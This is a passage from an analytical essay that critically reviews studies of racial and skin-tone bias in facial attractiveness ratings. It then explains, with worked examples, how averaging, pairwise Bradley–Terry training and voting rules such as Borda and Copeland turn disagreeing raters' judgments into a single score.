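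These categories are rough. According to the preprint, face-based classifiers filled in gender and ethnicity for the 23% of records that lacked this information. In the Complexity Science Hub's *Fashion looks more diverse today, but the body ideal hasn't changed in 25 years*, Louis Boucherie says the division into White and non-White is coarse but the only one that works for the whole dataset. There are fewer data on men, and they show less change.

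The hiring records show whom the industry hired, not what the public found attractive. Wider casting may have changed people's tastes or followed a change that had already happened, but the records cannot establish either. For direct evidence, researchers would need to show the same photographs to similar panels several years apart.

### When the photographs differ as well as the raters

A difference in average ratings between groups of faces is harder to interpret than a difference between groups of raters, because the photographs may not be comparable. *A Facial Attractiveness Account of Gender Asymmetries in Interracial Marriage* (Lewis, 2012) used 600 photographs from Facebook, 100 of each sex from each of three racial groups. Forty students at Cardiff University each rated the 300 faces of the opposite sex from 1 to 10.

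| Group | Men's faces, average from women | Women's faces, average from men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.78 | 5.51 |
| Black | 4.99 | 4.72 |
| White | 4.57 | 5.07 |

These students ranked the racial groups in opposite orders for photographs of men and photographs of women, so even they had no single racial ranking. Scores also overlapped considerably between groups. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen photograph of an Asian woman would outscore one of a White woman only about 60% of the time.

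Lewis reports that the order was the same whatever the rater's ethnicity, but the panel was too small to establish this. It had 29 White, 5 Black and 6 Asian students. Only two Black men and three Asian men rated the women's faces, and only three Black women and three Asian women rated the men's. Lewis found no significant interaction between the race of the rater and that of the face, but with so few raters, only a very large one would have been detectable. The averages mainly reflect the ratings of White students at one British university.

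The photographs are an even bigger problem, because race coincided with region. A research assistant took the White faces from Facebook groups linked to colleges and universities in the UK, the Black faces from similar groups in sub-Saharan Africa, and the Asian faces from groups in East Asia. The photographs may also have differed by region in other ways, such as cameras, lighting, clothing, editing and ideas of what makes a good profile picture. Lewis argues that people everywhere choose flattering pictures of themselves, and that under 1% of the accounts had no picture of a face. Both points may be true, but they do not show that the pictures were equally flattering. Lewis then uses the averages to explain patterns of interracial marriage and offers a speculative evolutionary account of them, but this evidence is too weak to support either.

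Standardised photographs give different results. Gulati and colleagues compared faces from six ethnic categories in the Chicago Face Database and found no significant difference in attractiveness, with or without the filter. However, they compared median scores, which can miss small differences. Sano and Kawabata's Japanese raters scored White faces from the same database somewhat higher, but the effect was small, and the differences between racial groups did not depend significantly on the sex of the face. The reversal between men and women that Lewis found therefore did not appear. The controlled photographs or the different raters might explain its absence.

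Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011), in *Variability in photos of the same face*, found that attractiveness varied more between photographs of one person than between people. *Misleading first impressions* (2014) reports similar results for various social judgments. Gogan, Beaudry and Oldmeadow, in *Within-Person Variability in First Impressions From Faces*, had 95 people rate 20 photographs of each of 17 individuals. Attractiveness tended to vary less between photographs than trustworthiness or dominance did, so it may be one of the steadier impressions.

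Gulati and colleagues' filter raised the average rating from 3.57 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale without changing who was in the pictures. That increase is larger than the largest gap between racial groups in Lewis's results, 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. If people in one region edited their pictures more often or more skilfully than people in another, the editing alone could produce a sizeable gap between the two regions' average ratings.

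Using the same camera and lighting for everyone removes some of these differences, but the people photographed are still volunteers. Lewis points out that people who are self-conscious about their appearance are less likely to volunteer, and their reluctance could vary between groups. If a dataset builder recruits one group from a university and another from a modelling agency, the samples will be unequal even if everyone is photographed the same way.

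Adding a second group of raters can partly separate the effect of the photographs from the effect of the raters' preferences. Suppose European raters give one set of photographs an average of 5.0 and another set 4.5, while East Asian raters give them 4.7 and 4.6. The gap is 0.5 points for the first group and 0.1 for the second. Because both groups saw the same pictures, the difference of 0.4 must come from a difference in how they responded. The shared gap of 0.1 could come from the photographs or from a preference that both groups hold, and adding more groups would not settle which. To detect a shared bias, researchers need to change one feature of the same photograph, such as skin tone, and measure how the ratings change.

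## Skin tone in attractiveness ratings

Experiments that alter the skin tone in a photograph can show whether raters share a preference for lighter skin. They are of interest partly because of evidence that skin tone affects people's lives in many other ways. The writer Alice Walker coined the term colorism in 1983. Vitro and Carter, in *Sex Matters*, quote her definition: "prejudicial or preferential treatment of same-race people based solely on their color." Many researchers now use the word for unequal treatment by skin tone between racial groups as well as within them, usually in favour of lighter skin. Vitro and Carter cite research that connects Black Americans' skin tone with their wages, education, health and treatment by the criminal justice system.

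### Changing the skin tone of a photograph

*Effects of facial skin pigmentation on social judgments in a Mexican population* (Martínez-Ramírez, Puts and colleagues, 2023) used photographs of 16 young men, eight European American and eight Me'Phaa, an Indigenous people of Mexico. The researchers averaged the skin colour of 30 men from each group to obtain a light and a dark standard. They then made a light and a dark version of each face by adding or subtracting 70% of the difference between the standards, without changing the face's shape. Through a website, 700 Mexican adults each rated six images from 1 to 9, and nobody saw the same man twice.

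| Average attractiveness | Unedited | Light version | Dark version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me'Phaa faces | 2.50 | 3.75 | 2.94 |
| European American faces | 4.30 | 4.77 | 3.30 |

Lightening the Me'Phaa faces raised their average rating from 2.50 to 3.75, and darkening the European American faces lowered theirs from 4.30 to 3.30. With the skin tones swapped, the Me'Phaa men scored higher than the European American men.

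These two changes don't reflect skin tone alone, because the software also smoothed away spots, freckles and wrinkles. The dark versions of the Me'Phaa faces had roughly the men's natural skin tone, yet they scored 2.94, while the originals scored 2.50. Comparing the two edited versions with each other is safer, since both were smoothed. The light version scored 0.81 points higher than the dark one for Me'Phaa faces and 1.47 points higher for European American faces. The before-and-after figures therefore overstate the effect of skin tone for Me'Phaa faces and understate it for European American ones.

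Even in versions with the same skin tone, the European American faces scored higher, by 1.02 points when light and 0.36 when dark. The raters may have preferred European features, but two laboratories had taken the photographs with different cameras and lighting, so this part of the gap is hard to interpret. Amd (2024), in *Intra-group differences in skin tone influence evaluative and perceptual face processing*, distinguishes a preference for lighter skin on anyone from a preference for lighter skin combined with European features. The Mexican raters clearly showed the first preference and may also have had the second, since skin tone had a larger effect on their ratings of European American faces.

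Martínez-Ramírez and colleagues found that lighter faces scored higher for attractiveness than darker ones. If women had evolved a preference for darker skin in men, the darker faces should have scored higher. The result fits the other explanation they considered, that Mexicans learned to connect light skin with status during three centuries of colonial rule, though the experiment did not test where the preference came from.

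The researchers plotted their model's errors against the raters' own skin tone and ethnicity and saw no clear effect, but this check was weak. If lighter-skinned raters had favoured the light versions and darker-skinned raters the dark ones, the errors could have cancelled out. More than three quarters of the raters also placed themselves within three neighbouring tones on an 11-tone palette, which left few people at either end to compare.

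### Unedited photographs

*Skin coloration is a culturally-specific cue for attractiveness, healthiness, and youthfulness* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that experiments with edited photographs may exaggerate the importance of skin colour. Software often shifts the whole face by the same amount, whereas real skin varies from cheek to forehead, and some researchers have made changes larger than any found in nature. This criticism applies only partly to the Mexican experiment. Its light and dark versions differed by about 14 units on the standard 0-to-100 lightness scale, compared with a difference of about 11 between the two groups' natural averages.

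Lu and colleagues used calibrated photographs of 40 Chinese and 40 western European people, with their skin unaltered. At the University of Leeds, 22 Chinese and 22 western European observers rated the attractiveness of every face on a seven-point scale. When Chinese observers judged Chinese faces, each extra unit of lightness went with a rating about 0.22 points higher. Lightness had no significant effect when they judged European faces or when western Europeans judged either group. Western Europeans gave higher ratings to Chinese faces with yellower skin, which Lu and colleagues attribute to a preference for tanned skin.

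The difference between the two groups' responses to lightness was itself significant. A significant result in only one group would not have been enough to infer a cultural difference. The difference also agrees with Zhan and colleagues' finding that Chinese men preferred lighter complexions than average while European men preferred darker ones.

The measured effect among the Chinese observers may still be too large. Lu and colleagues asked for a score "based on the skin color," which drew attention to the feature they were studying. In unedited photographs, lightness also varies with other things, including age. The Chinese observers guessed that lighter Chinese faces were younger, by about 0.7 years per unit of lightness, so some of their apparent preference for light skin could be a preference for youth.

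### How much skin tone matters to different raters

In *The impact of skin tone on perceived facial beauty*, Vera Cruz and Mullet (2014) tried to compare the importance of skin tone and face shape. They took photographs of three women of mixed African and European ancestry and made a lighter and a darker version of each. Sixty people in Maputo, Mozambique, and 60 in Toulouse, France, rated all nine images for beauty. Participants saw three of the images per session, mixed with 22 other faces, and the sessions were about two weeks apart. None realised that the same women were reappearing with different skin tones.

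Skin tone accounted for about 5% of the variance in the scores and face shape for 85%. Vera Cruz and Mullet conclude that tone matters much less than shape, but their choice of faces made this result very likely. They chose the three women because a pilot panel had rated them very differently, with averages of about 14, 10 and 4 on a 20-point scale. If the women had been similarly attractive, tone would have accounted for a larger share of the variance.

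The 5% also doesn't measure a preference for lighter skin, because Vera Cruz and Mullet ordered each person's three skin tones from least to most liked before averaging. They did this because opposite preferences would cancel in a plain average. The most and least liked tones differed by about two points out of 20 on average. This is probably an overestimate, since even someone indifferent to skin tone would rate one tone highest and another lowest by chance.

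The direction of people's preferences is more informative:

| Skin tone the person rated highest | Mozambique | France |
|---|---|---|
| White | 38 | 22 |
| Intermediate | 12 | 20 |
| Black | 10 | 18 |

In Toulouse, raters split almost evenly among the three tones, so a plain average would show little effect even if many of them cared about skin tone. In Maputo, almost two thirds of the raters preferred the lightest version. Averaging more people like them would not remove this bias, because most of them share it. The bias was also stronger in the African city than in the European one, so people evidently do not simply prefer skin like that of the people around them.

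Attractiveness ratings can peak at medium skin tones rather than rise steadily with lightness. *Attractiveness as a Function of Skin Tone and Facial Features* (Stepanova and Strube, 2018) varied men's faces from dark to light and from African to European features. In its second experiment, faces with medium skin tones and mixed features scored highest, and faces with dark skin and African features scored above those with light skin and European features. With a pattern like this, the apparent effect of lightness depends on which faces a researcher chooses, because scores would rise from dark to medium skin and fall from medium to light.

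Amd asked 305 Melanesian and Polynesian students at the University of the South Pacific to rate 32 faces from the Chicago Face Database on a five-point scale. Among men's faces, lighter ones scored somewhat higher than darker ones, by 0.17 standard deviations for attractive men and 0.22 for less attractive men. At that difference, a rating of a lighter face would be higher than a rating of a darker one about 55% of the time. Women's faces showed no reliable difference overall. Among attractive Latin faces of both sexes and less attractive White women, the darker faces scored higher.

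Because Amd compared different people instead of editing photographs, each of these comparisons rests on a handful of faces. The lighter and darker groups of less attractive men had almost the same average brightness, 0.70 and 0.68 on Amd's measure, but had the largest difference in ratings. For attractive women, the brightness gap was three times as wide, 0.76 against 0.70, but the ratings hardly differed. Other features of the faces probably explain much of the result. Participants again tended to favour the lighter of the attractive men in Amd's sorting and reaction-time tasks, but these tasks used the same 32 faces and so have the same problem.

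Of the 288 male and female students, 47 said they wanted lighter skin, 25 wanted darker skin, and 216 wanted to keep their own. But more of them wanted darker-skinned friends than lighter-skinned ones.

The experiments leave it unclear whether raters penalise darker skin more in women than in men. Martínez-Ramírez and colleagues showed raters only men, and Vera Cruz and Mullet showed them only women. Vitro and Carter surveyed American students about their attitudes and found that men gave skin tone more weight in attraction than women did, but they did not collect ratings of faces. Vitro and Carter, like Vera Cruz and Mullet, cite Hill's 2002 analysis of a national survey of Black Americans. Black interviewers in that survey gave higher attractiveness ratings to respondents they judged to have lighter skin, and the connection was stronger for women. However, the same interviewer made both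 judgments, so an impression of attractiveness could have influenced the judgment of skin tone, or the reverse.

### Interviewers' ratings and the claim that they are objective

Much of the other survey evidence comes from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent to Adult Health (Add Health), which began in the 1994–95 school year with 20,745 American pupils and has interviewed them repeatedly since. In each of the first four rounds, the interviewer rated the respondent's physical attractiveness from 1, "very unattractive," to 5, "very attractive." Interviewers rated people they had just spent time with, usually at home, rather than photographs, so they could have reacted to clothes, manner or surroundings. Only one interviewer rated each person per round.

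In May 2011, the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa of the London School of Economics used these ratings in a blog post for *Psychology Today*. He described them as objective and concluded that Black women were less attractive than other women. Readers immediately protested. Lemieux reported in *Essence* that the site changed "Less" in the title to "Rated Less" and then removed the post. The new title at least made clear that the evidence was interviewers' ratings, not a property of the women.

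Within days, Wicherts and Kaufman (2011) reanalysed the same data in *An independent analysis of race differences in ratings of attractiveness*. They first checked whether different interviewers agreed about the same woman. Ratings from any two rounds correlated at only 0.11 to 0.30. Women's looks can change over several years, but the first two rounds were fairly close together and still correlated at only 0.30, far lower than we would expect if the interviewers were measuring an objective quality.

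Wicherts and Kaufman also found that Kanazawa had wrongly treated every rating as independent, although some interviewers rated dozens of women and some were more generous than others. Once they allowed for differences between interviewers, the racial groups did not differ significantly in any of the four rounds. Kanazawa had also left out the fourth round. Calculated from the counts that Wicherts and Kaufman published, the gap between the average ratings of White and Black women was about 0.25 points in the first round, when the women were about 16, and 0.06 in the fourth, when they were about 29.

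The interviewers may still have rated the groups differently. The result for the fourth round narrowly missed statistical significance, and Wicherts and Kaufman warn that their method might not detect a small difference. But even if every interviewer had found the same large gap, Kanazawa's conclusion would not follow, because a shared prejudice could also produce that agreement.

### Differences within one racial group

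In *Leveraging Genomic Data to Document Within-Race Attractiveness Penalties Among Black Americans*, Taddess, Zhang and Trejo (2026) returned to Add Health to ask whether interviewers gave lower ratings to Black Americans whose features were more typical of African ancestry. Comparing Black respondents with one another largely removes the effect of racial labels, since interviewers classified more than 98% of them as Black.

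To measure those features independently of the interviewer's impression, Taddess and colleagues used DNA from saliva samples that respondents had given in the fourth round. A computer program compared each person's DNA with that of reference groups from sub-Saharan Africa, Europe, East Asia and the Indigenous Americas, and estimated what share was most similar to each. For the 2,087 Black respondents, the shares averaged 81% African and 18% European but varied considerably. These shares stand in for inherited features such as skin tone, hair texture and facial structure, which tend to vary with ancestry. The interviewers did not know the DNA results and could respond only to what they saw and heard. Taddess and colleagues stress that their findings do not imply an objective standard of attractiveness.

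In simplified form, their main model is

rating = age effect + interviewer effect + group effect + b × African similarity + error

The interviewer effect, which statisticians call a fixed effect, gives each interviewer a separate baseline. With this included, b measures how ratings change with African similarity after adjusting for age and the interviewer's leniency. Interviewers met about 25 people per round but only about five Black respondents, so Taddess and colleagues estimated each baseline from everyone the interviewer had rated.

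Among Black respondents, each additional 10 percentage points of African similarity was associated with a rating 0.109 standard deviations (SD) lower. The chance of a "very attractive" rating fell by 3.5 percentage points, or about a quarter. Taddess and colleagues predicted a difference of 0.52 SD, or a little over 0.4 points on the five-point scale, between a person at the 5th percentile of African similarity (46%) and one at the 95th (94%). The raw gap between Black and White respondents' average ratings was only 0.094 SD.

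These two figures are not directly comparable, because 0.52 is a difference between people near the two ends of a range and 0.094 is a difference between two averages. A more typical difference in African similarity among Black respondents, 13 percentage points, corresponds to about 0.14 SD, or roughly 2% of the variance in the ratings. Single ratings by different interviewers are very noisy, though, and a small consistent penalty can still affect averages over many people.

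The penalty fell by about a third, to 0.072 SD per 10 points, when Taddess and colleagues controlled for recorded skin tone, hair colour, eye colour, perceived race, and family and neighbourhood circumstances. They infer that interviewers were also responding to features other than skin tone. This is plausible, but each person's skin tone was recorded by one interviewer, who chose from five categories. Some of the remaining penalty could reflect differences in skin tone that these categories were too coarse to capture.

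The penalty was almost the same for men and women, which does not fit the idea that colorism affects ratings of women more. It was largest in the South, at 0.145 SD per 10 points, and undetectable in the West. It was also larger for Black interviewers (0.159 SD) than for White ones (0.061 SD), though both were clearly different from zero.

Taddess and colleagues suggest that Black interviewers, who on average know more Black people, may distinguish more finely among them. Part of the difference arose because Black interviewers were more willing to give high ratings to Black respondents with low African similarity. Region may also have contributed. The study examined interviewer race and region separately, so if Black interviewers worked disproportionately in the South, the two comparisons may partly reflect the same effect. Whatever the explanation, recruiting more Black raters would not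 by itself remove this penalty from an average.

### Why the gap between groups is so small

White respondents had about 1% African similarity. Taddess and colleagues estimated that if the trend among Black respondents continued down to that level, White respondents would have scored roughly 0.75 SD above Black respondents, about eight times the gap they observed.

They think interviewers may have concealed most of the gap between Black and White respondents. On this account, interviewers did not want to appear prejudiced, so they adjusted their ratings, perhaps unconsciously, until the two groups came out nearly equal, but the adjustment was too crude to remove the differences among Black respondents. If so, surveys of this kind greatly understate how unequally people judge the two groups.

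Interviewers could have produced the same pattern without concealing anything. The middle of the Add Health scale is "about average," but the scale does not define which people the average includes. An interviewer who compares each person with others of the same race will give every group a similar mean, but will still give lower scores to people whose features they like less than is usual for that group. Ma and colleagues asked the raters for the Chicago Face Database to compare each face with others of the same race, and other people may do so without being asked.

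When Taddess and colleagues pooled the racial groups, the penalty shrank from 0.109 to 0.010 SD per 10 points. Both explanations predict this, but the results by interviewer race help to choose between them. White and Black respondents differ by about 80 percentage points in average African similarity. Extending each interviewer group's slope over that distance predicts a gap in ratings of about 0.5 SD for White interviewers and 1.3 SD for Black interviewers. But Black respondents got similar average ratings from Black interviewers and from others, and no group of interviewers showed a gap anywhere near that size. If concealment is the explanation, Black interviewers must have concealed more than twice as much as White interviewers, although they presumably had less reason to fear seeming prejudiced against Black people. Comparison within each group explains the pattern more simply.

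The large gap may also not exist. Nine in ten Black respondents had between 46% and 94% African similarity, and the linear trend may not continue down to 1%. If interviewers preferred intermediate features, as Stepanova and Strube's participants did, ratings would rise as African similarity fell from 94%, then level off or drop before it reached White respondents' levels. The evidence for the penalty among Black respondents is strong, but the much larger hidden gap is speculative. To test for the gap directly, researchers could ask some raters to compare each face with faces of all races and others to compare it only with faces of the same race.

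### Dating and earnings

Taddess and colleagues see online dating data as support for a hidden gap, because users have no interviewer to impress. Bruch and Newman (2018), in *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets*, studied heterosexual users of a free dating site in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle during January 2014. They ranked users by the first messages they received, using PageRank to give more weight to messages from users who were themselves in demand. Asian women and White men ranked highest on average. According to Taddess and colleagues, White users averaged the 53rd percentile and Black users the 40th, a difference they equate to about 0.33 SD.

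That is more than three times the gap in Add Health, but less than half of the 0.75 SD that extending the trend would predict. It also reflects more than looks. Bruch and Newman found that desirability varied with age and education, and they note that a user might message someone because of their description or income as well as their picture. They also cite evidence that people on dating sites strongly tend to seek partners of their own race. If most users are White, this tendency alone would leave Black users with fewer messages. The dating data show that racial inequality in demand for partners can be larger than interviewers' ratings suggest, but they cannot show how much of it comes from judgments of appearance.

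*Beholding inequality* (Monk, Esposito and Lee, 2021) used Add Health data and found that the earnings gap between people rated more and less attractive matched or exceeded the Black–White earnings gap. Among African Americans, it also matched or exceeded the earnings gap between men and women. Taddess and colleagues report that Monk and colleagues had already found a Black–White gap in attractiveness ratings of only 0.08 SD, and a gap of roughly 0.2 SD between Black respondents with light and dark skin.

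An early version of *Beholding Inequality* (Monk, Esposito and Lee, 2017) reports that Black women whom interviewers had rated above average in attractiveness later earned about 18% more than other Black women, after adjusting for education, occupation and similar factors. For White men, White women and Black men, the difference was about 10%. The margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be the same for Black women as for the other groups. These figures also do not show that judgments of appearance caused the pay differences, because interviewers may have given higher ratings to people who were healthier, more confident or better dressed. But if employers respond to appearance as the interviewers did, a ratings penalty within a racial group could lower some members' pay even when the groups' average ratings are nearly equal.

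Someone building a photograph dataset could easily miss such a penalty. Comparing the average scores of Black and White faces would reveal almost nothing if the raters had judged each face against others of the same race. Standardising scores within each racial group, as some users of the Chicago Face Database do, would equalise the group averages but leave the penalty for darker faces within each group. To find it, the builder would have to record each face's skin tone or, better, have people rate lighter and darker versions of the same photographs.

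## What averaging and pairwise training compute when raters disagree

Recruiting more raters will not remove a penalty for darker skin that most people share, or make people with different tastes agree. Training still has to turn their disagreement into one score per face. Average ratings and pairwise comparisons can lead to different scores, so the same people's opinions can produce opposite rankings.

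### Squared error and the mean

Suppose a model has to give one face a single score, c. Training with squared error looks for the c that makes the average of (c − rating)² as small as possible. That average splits into two parts:

average of (c − rating)² = (c − mean rating)² + variance of the ratings

The choice of c doesn't affect the variance, so the best score is the mean. Training on every individual rating therefore gives the same target as averaging first, at least if every face has the same number of ratings.

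Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this for data with hidden context. That is their term for anything that affects a preference but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was. Least-squares training gives each option its average score over all the hidden contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs.

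Now suppose 60% of raters give face A a 4 and face B a 2, while the other 40% give A a 1 and B a 5. The means are

A: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8

B: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2

A model trained on these means ranks B higher, although most people prefer A. This happens because the minority scores B four points above A, while the majority scores A only two points above B.

The result depends on who was asked. If the people who prefer A made up 70% of the panel, A would lead by 3.1 to 2.9. The result also depends on how people use the scale. If the minority in the original panel had the same preference but answered 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 5, A would lead by 3.2 to 2.8. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a four-point gap reflects a strong preference or a habit of using the ends of the scale. Correcting for leniency, as the current MEBeauty labels do, would not help here, because both groups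 already give the two faces an average of 3.

The result also depends on using squared error, which penalises a two-point miss four times as much as a one-point miss. Absolute error penalises it twice as much, and training with it produces the median instead of the mean. The medians here are 4 for A and 2 for B, so A would score two points higher.

### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

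An average can only be wrong relative to some standard, and for attractiveness somebody has to state what the standard is. It could be the average rating that all adults in a country would give, or the rating that the same panel would give if skin tone had no effect on them. Each rating is then

rating = reference value + b + individual deviation

where b is the bias that all the raters share. If the individual deviations are independent of one another, average out to zero and have variance s², the mean of n raters has

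expected squared error = b² + s²/n

With b = 0.5 and s = 1, the error falls quickly at first and then hardly at all:

| Raters | From shared bias | From individual deviations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

Four raters with no shared bias would do as well as an unlimited number of raters with this one.

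Whether a preference belongs in b or in s² depends on the standard and the panel. If the standard is a population's average and the raters are a random sample of that population, private taste is part of s², and its size (roughly 30% to 50% of the stable variance for faces) affects only how many raters the builder needs. If all the raters are between 18 and 27, whatever preferences that age group shares are part of b, and a panel with a wider range of ages would reduce it. But if the standard is a rating unaffected by skin tone, even a representative panel's ratings will include the population's bias.

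A bias that is the same for every face shifts all the labels equally and doesn't change the ranking. Skin-tone bias is more serious because it varies from face to face. A larger panel of the Mexican raters described earlier would only have measured their preference for the lighter versions more precisely.

The usual reliability checks do not catch a bias that all raters share. Such a bias raises the scores of some faces and lowers those of others, which usually widens the spread between the faces' averages. The wider spread raises the correlation between raters and therefore Cronbach's alpha, so a shared prejudice can make a panel look more reliable.

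Errors can also be correlated without being shared by every rater, for instance if several raters discuss their answers. If every pair of raters has deviations that correlate at 0.1, the variance of the mean never falls below a tenth of s², however large the panel.

### Pairwise training and the Borda count

If the same people compare A and B directly, 60% choose A, so the Bradley–Terry model gives A the higher score, even though B has the higher mean rating. Both calculations are correct. The rankings differ because the mean depends on how far apart each person's scores are, while the comparison counts only how many people prefer each face.

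With more than two faces, pairwise training no longer follows the majority in this simple way. Add a face C, which the 60% rate 1 and the 40% rate 3. The majority now ranks the faces A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A. If everyone compares every pair, the faces win these shares of their comparisons:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
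| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

The last column is each face's Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed electing the candidate with the highest count. B wins here because everyone prefers it to C. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%, so adding a face that nobody ranks first reverses the order of A and B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the data contain hidden context, Bradley–Terry training gives one option a higher score than another if and only if it has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a model that can give each option any score regardless of the others. It covers only the order of the scores, not the distances between them.

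Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this field, give a short proof. They trace its central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results in 1929. Training stops improving the fit when a small change to any score makes no difference to the loss. For an option a, that condition is

sum over all options c of σ(score of a − score of c) = sum over all options c of p(a, c)

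Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry formula, and p(a, c) is the share of comparisons with c that a actually wins. An option's comparison with itself counts as one half on both sides. The right side is then the Borda count multiplied by the number of options, and the left side is the model's predicted total. The left side is the same increasing function of the option's own score for every option, so an option with a larger total on the right must have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow for a penalty on large scores, like the one Gray and colleagues used, and it does not change the order.

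In the example, solving these equations puts B about 0.31 above A and C about 1.24 below A. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when 60% actually choose A. More data would not correct this, because no set of three scores can match all three win rates. The odds of A beating B are 3 to 2, as are the odds of A beating C. A Bradley–Terry model can match both only by giving B and C equal scores, but every rater prefers B to C.

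*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out exactly when one score per item can match the data and what training does when it cannot. In that case, training finds the scores whose predicted win rates come closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If the builder of this three-face dataset showed A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would again get the highest score.

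Builders can also change the winner by tidying up the data first. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers of language models replace the individual answers for each pair with the majority's answer before training. The model then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Applied to the same raters and the same opinions, the methods so far give these results:

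| Method | A | B | C | Top face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 | B |
| Median rating | 4 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Share of comparisons won, A and B only | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | A |
| Share of comparisons won, all three faces | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| Majority contests won, all three faces | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

### The other faces in the dataset

If raters use the scale consistently, a face's mean rating does not depend on which other faces are in the dataset, but its Borda count always does. If Xie and colleagues had collected comparisons instead of ratings, the additional beautiful faces in SCUT-FBP would have made comparisons harder for every face to win, and the order of some pairs of faces might have reversed.

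Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, tested how often the mix of comparisons could change a ranking based on real opinions. They took 1,519 multiple-choice questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how strongly groups of different political leanings favoured each answer. They then calculated Borda counts while varying how often each answer appeared as an opponent. For 306 questions, or 20%, some change in the mix of opponents altered the ranking, and for 136 it altered the top answer. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the weight between answers was enough.

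The 20% is not an estimate for faces, because the data were survey answers and the researchers used a model to infer how strongly people preferred each option instead of asking them to compare the options. The result still suggests that reversals like the one in the three-face example are fairly common when groups disagree, though most rankings in the test stayed the same whichever alternatives the options were compared with.

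Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. If a dataset contains many photographs of similar-looking people, a face that tends to win comparisons against that type gains an advantage over one that tends to win against a rarer type. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options in crowded regions, but whoever applies it has to define how similar two faces must be to count as near-duplicates.

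Raters could also exploit the Borda count. In the three-face example, the 60% could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's count from 0.7 to 0.4. Paid raters of faces have little reason to do this, but users might if their feedback trains a product they rely on. Mean ratings have the same weakness, since a rater can exaggerate by giving only 1s and 5s.

### Shared bias and large majorities in pairwise data

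Pairwise training does not remove a shared bias either. If every rater prefers the light version of a face to the dark version, anyone who prefers the dark version to a third face must also prefer the light version to that face. The light version therefore wins at least as often as the dark version against every other face, and it wins every direct comparison between the two, so its Borda count is higher.

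Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove a related result and present it as a benefit. They consider people who want different things from a robot or other AI system but all strongly object to unsafe behaviour. If that objection outweighs any difference in their goals, a single reward model trained on all their comparisons will score every safe course of action above every unsafe one. The proof also holds for any other shared penalty that large, including one that reflects prejudice. Real skin-tone penalties are much too small to put every lighter face above every darker one, but they can still lower darker faces in the ranking.

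Lin and Brown also show that a large enough group can determine the entire ranking. The share needed depends on how many options are ranked between the disputed ones, and in the three-face example it is two thirds. If the majority makes up 60% of the raters, the learned ranking does not put A and B in the majority's order, but at 67% it would be A, B, C, and the minority would have no effect on the order. They confirmed the tendency with simulated robots. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the reward model overvalued the behaviour that group wanted.

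Both the Borda theorem and the argument about light and dark versions assume that the model can score each face independently of the others. A real network calculates every score with the same parameters, so changing one face's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this, a simple type of reward model that adds up weighted features of each option can learn to rank one option above another even when every rater prefers the other. The proof doesn't estimate how common such cases are. A network could therefore weaken a bias that all its raters share, or add one that none of them has.

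### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues give another description of the Borda count, which is easier to compare with a mean. The count converts each rater's scores into percentiles within that rater's own list, then averages the percentiles. Someone who uses the whole scale then has no more influence than someone who stays between 2 and 4. This corrects for different scale habits, but it also discards any information about how much people care.

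The loss can matter even when the majority and the mean agree. In an example from the same paper, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and option C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B has the highest Borda count, because 90% of people prefer it to C. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda's rule has long been criticised for favouring bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

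Shirali and colleagues give a case where ignoring how strongly people prefer an answer seems plainly wrong. Nine in ten people slightly prefer one chatbot answer, valuing it at 1 and the alternative at 0.5, while the tenth finds that answer offensive and values it at −10. Averaging favours the alternative, but pairwise training favours the offensive answer.

With faces, there can be a case against counting the strength of preferences. A few raters who intensely dislike some group's features would lower that group's mean ratings more than its Borda counts. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn more generally that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Whether the strength of a preference should count depends on the reason for it, which neither ratings nor comparisons record.

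### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, Bradley–Terry or otherwise, can in general recover the ranking by average score from pairwise comparisons. Their proof can be restated on a five-point scale. Suppose everyone would give face A a 3.

- In one population, half the people would rate face B 5 and half would rate it 2, so B's average is 3.5.
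- In another, half would rate B 4 and half would rate it 1, so B's average is 2.5.

In both populations, exactly half the people choose B over A. Because the comparisons are identical, any method that uses only them must give the same answer for both populations, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

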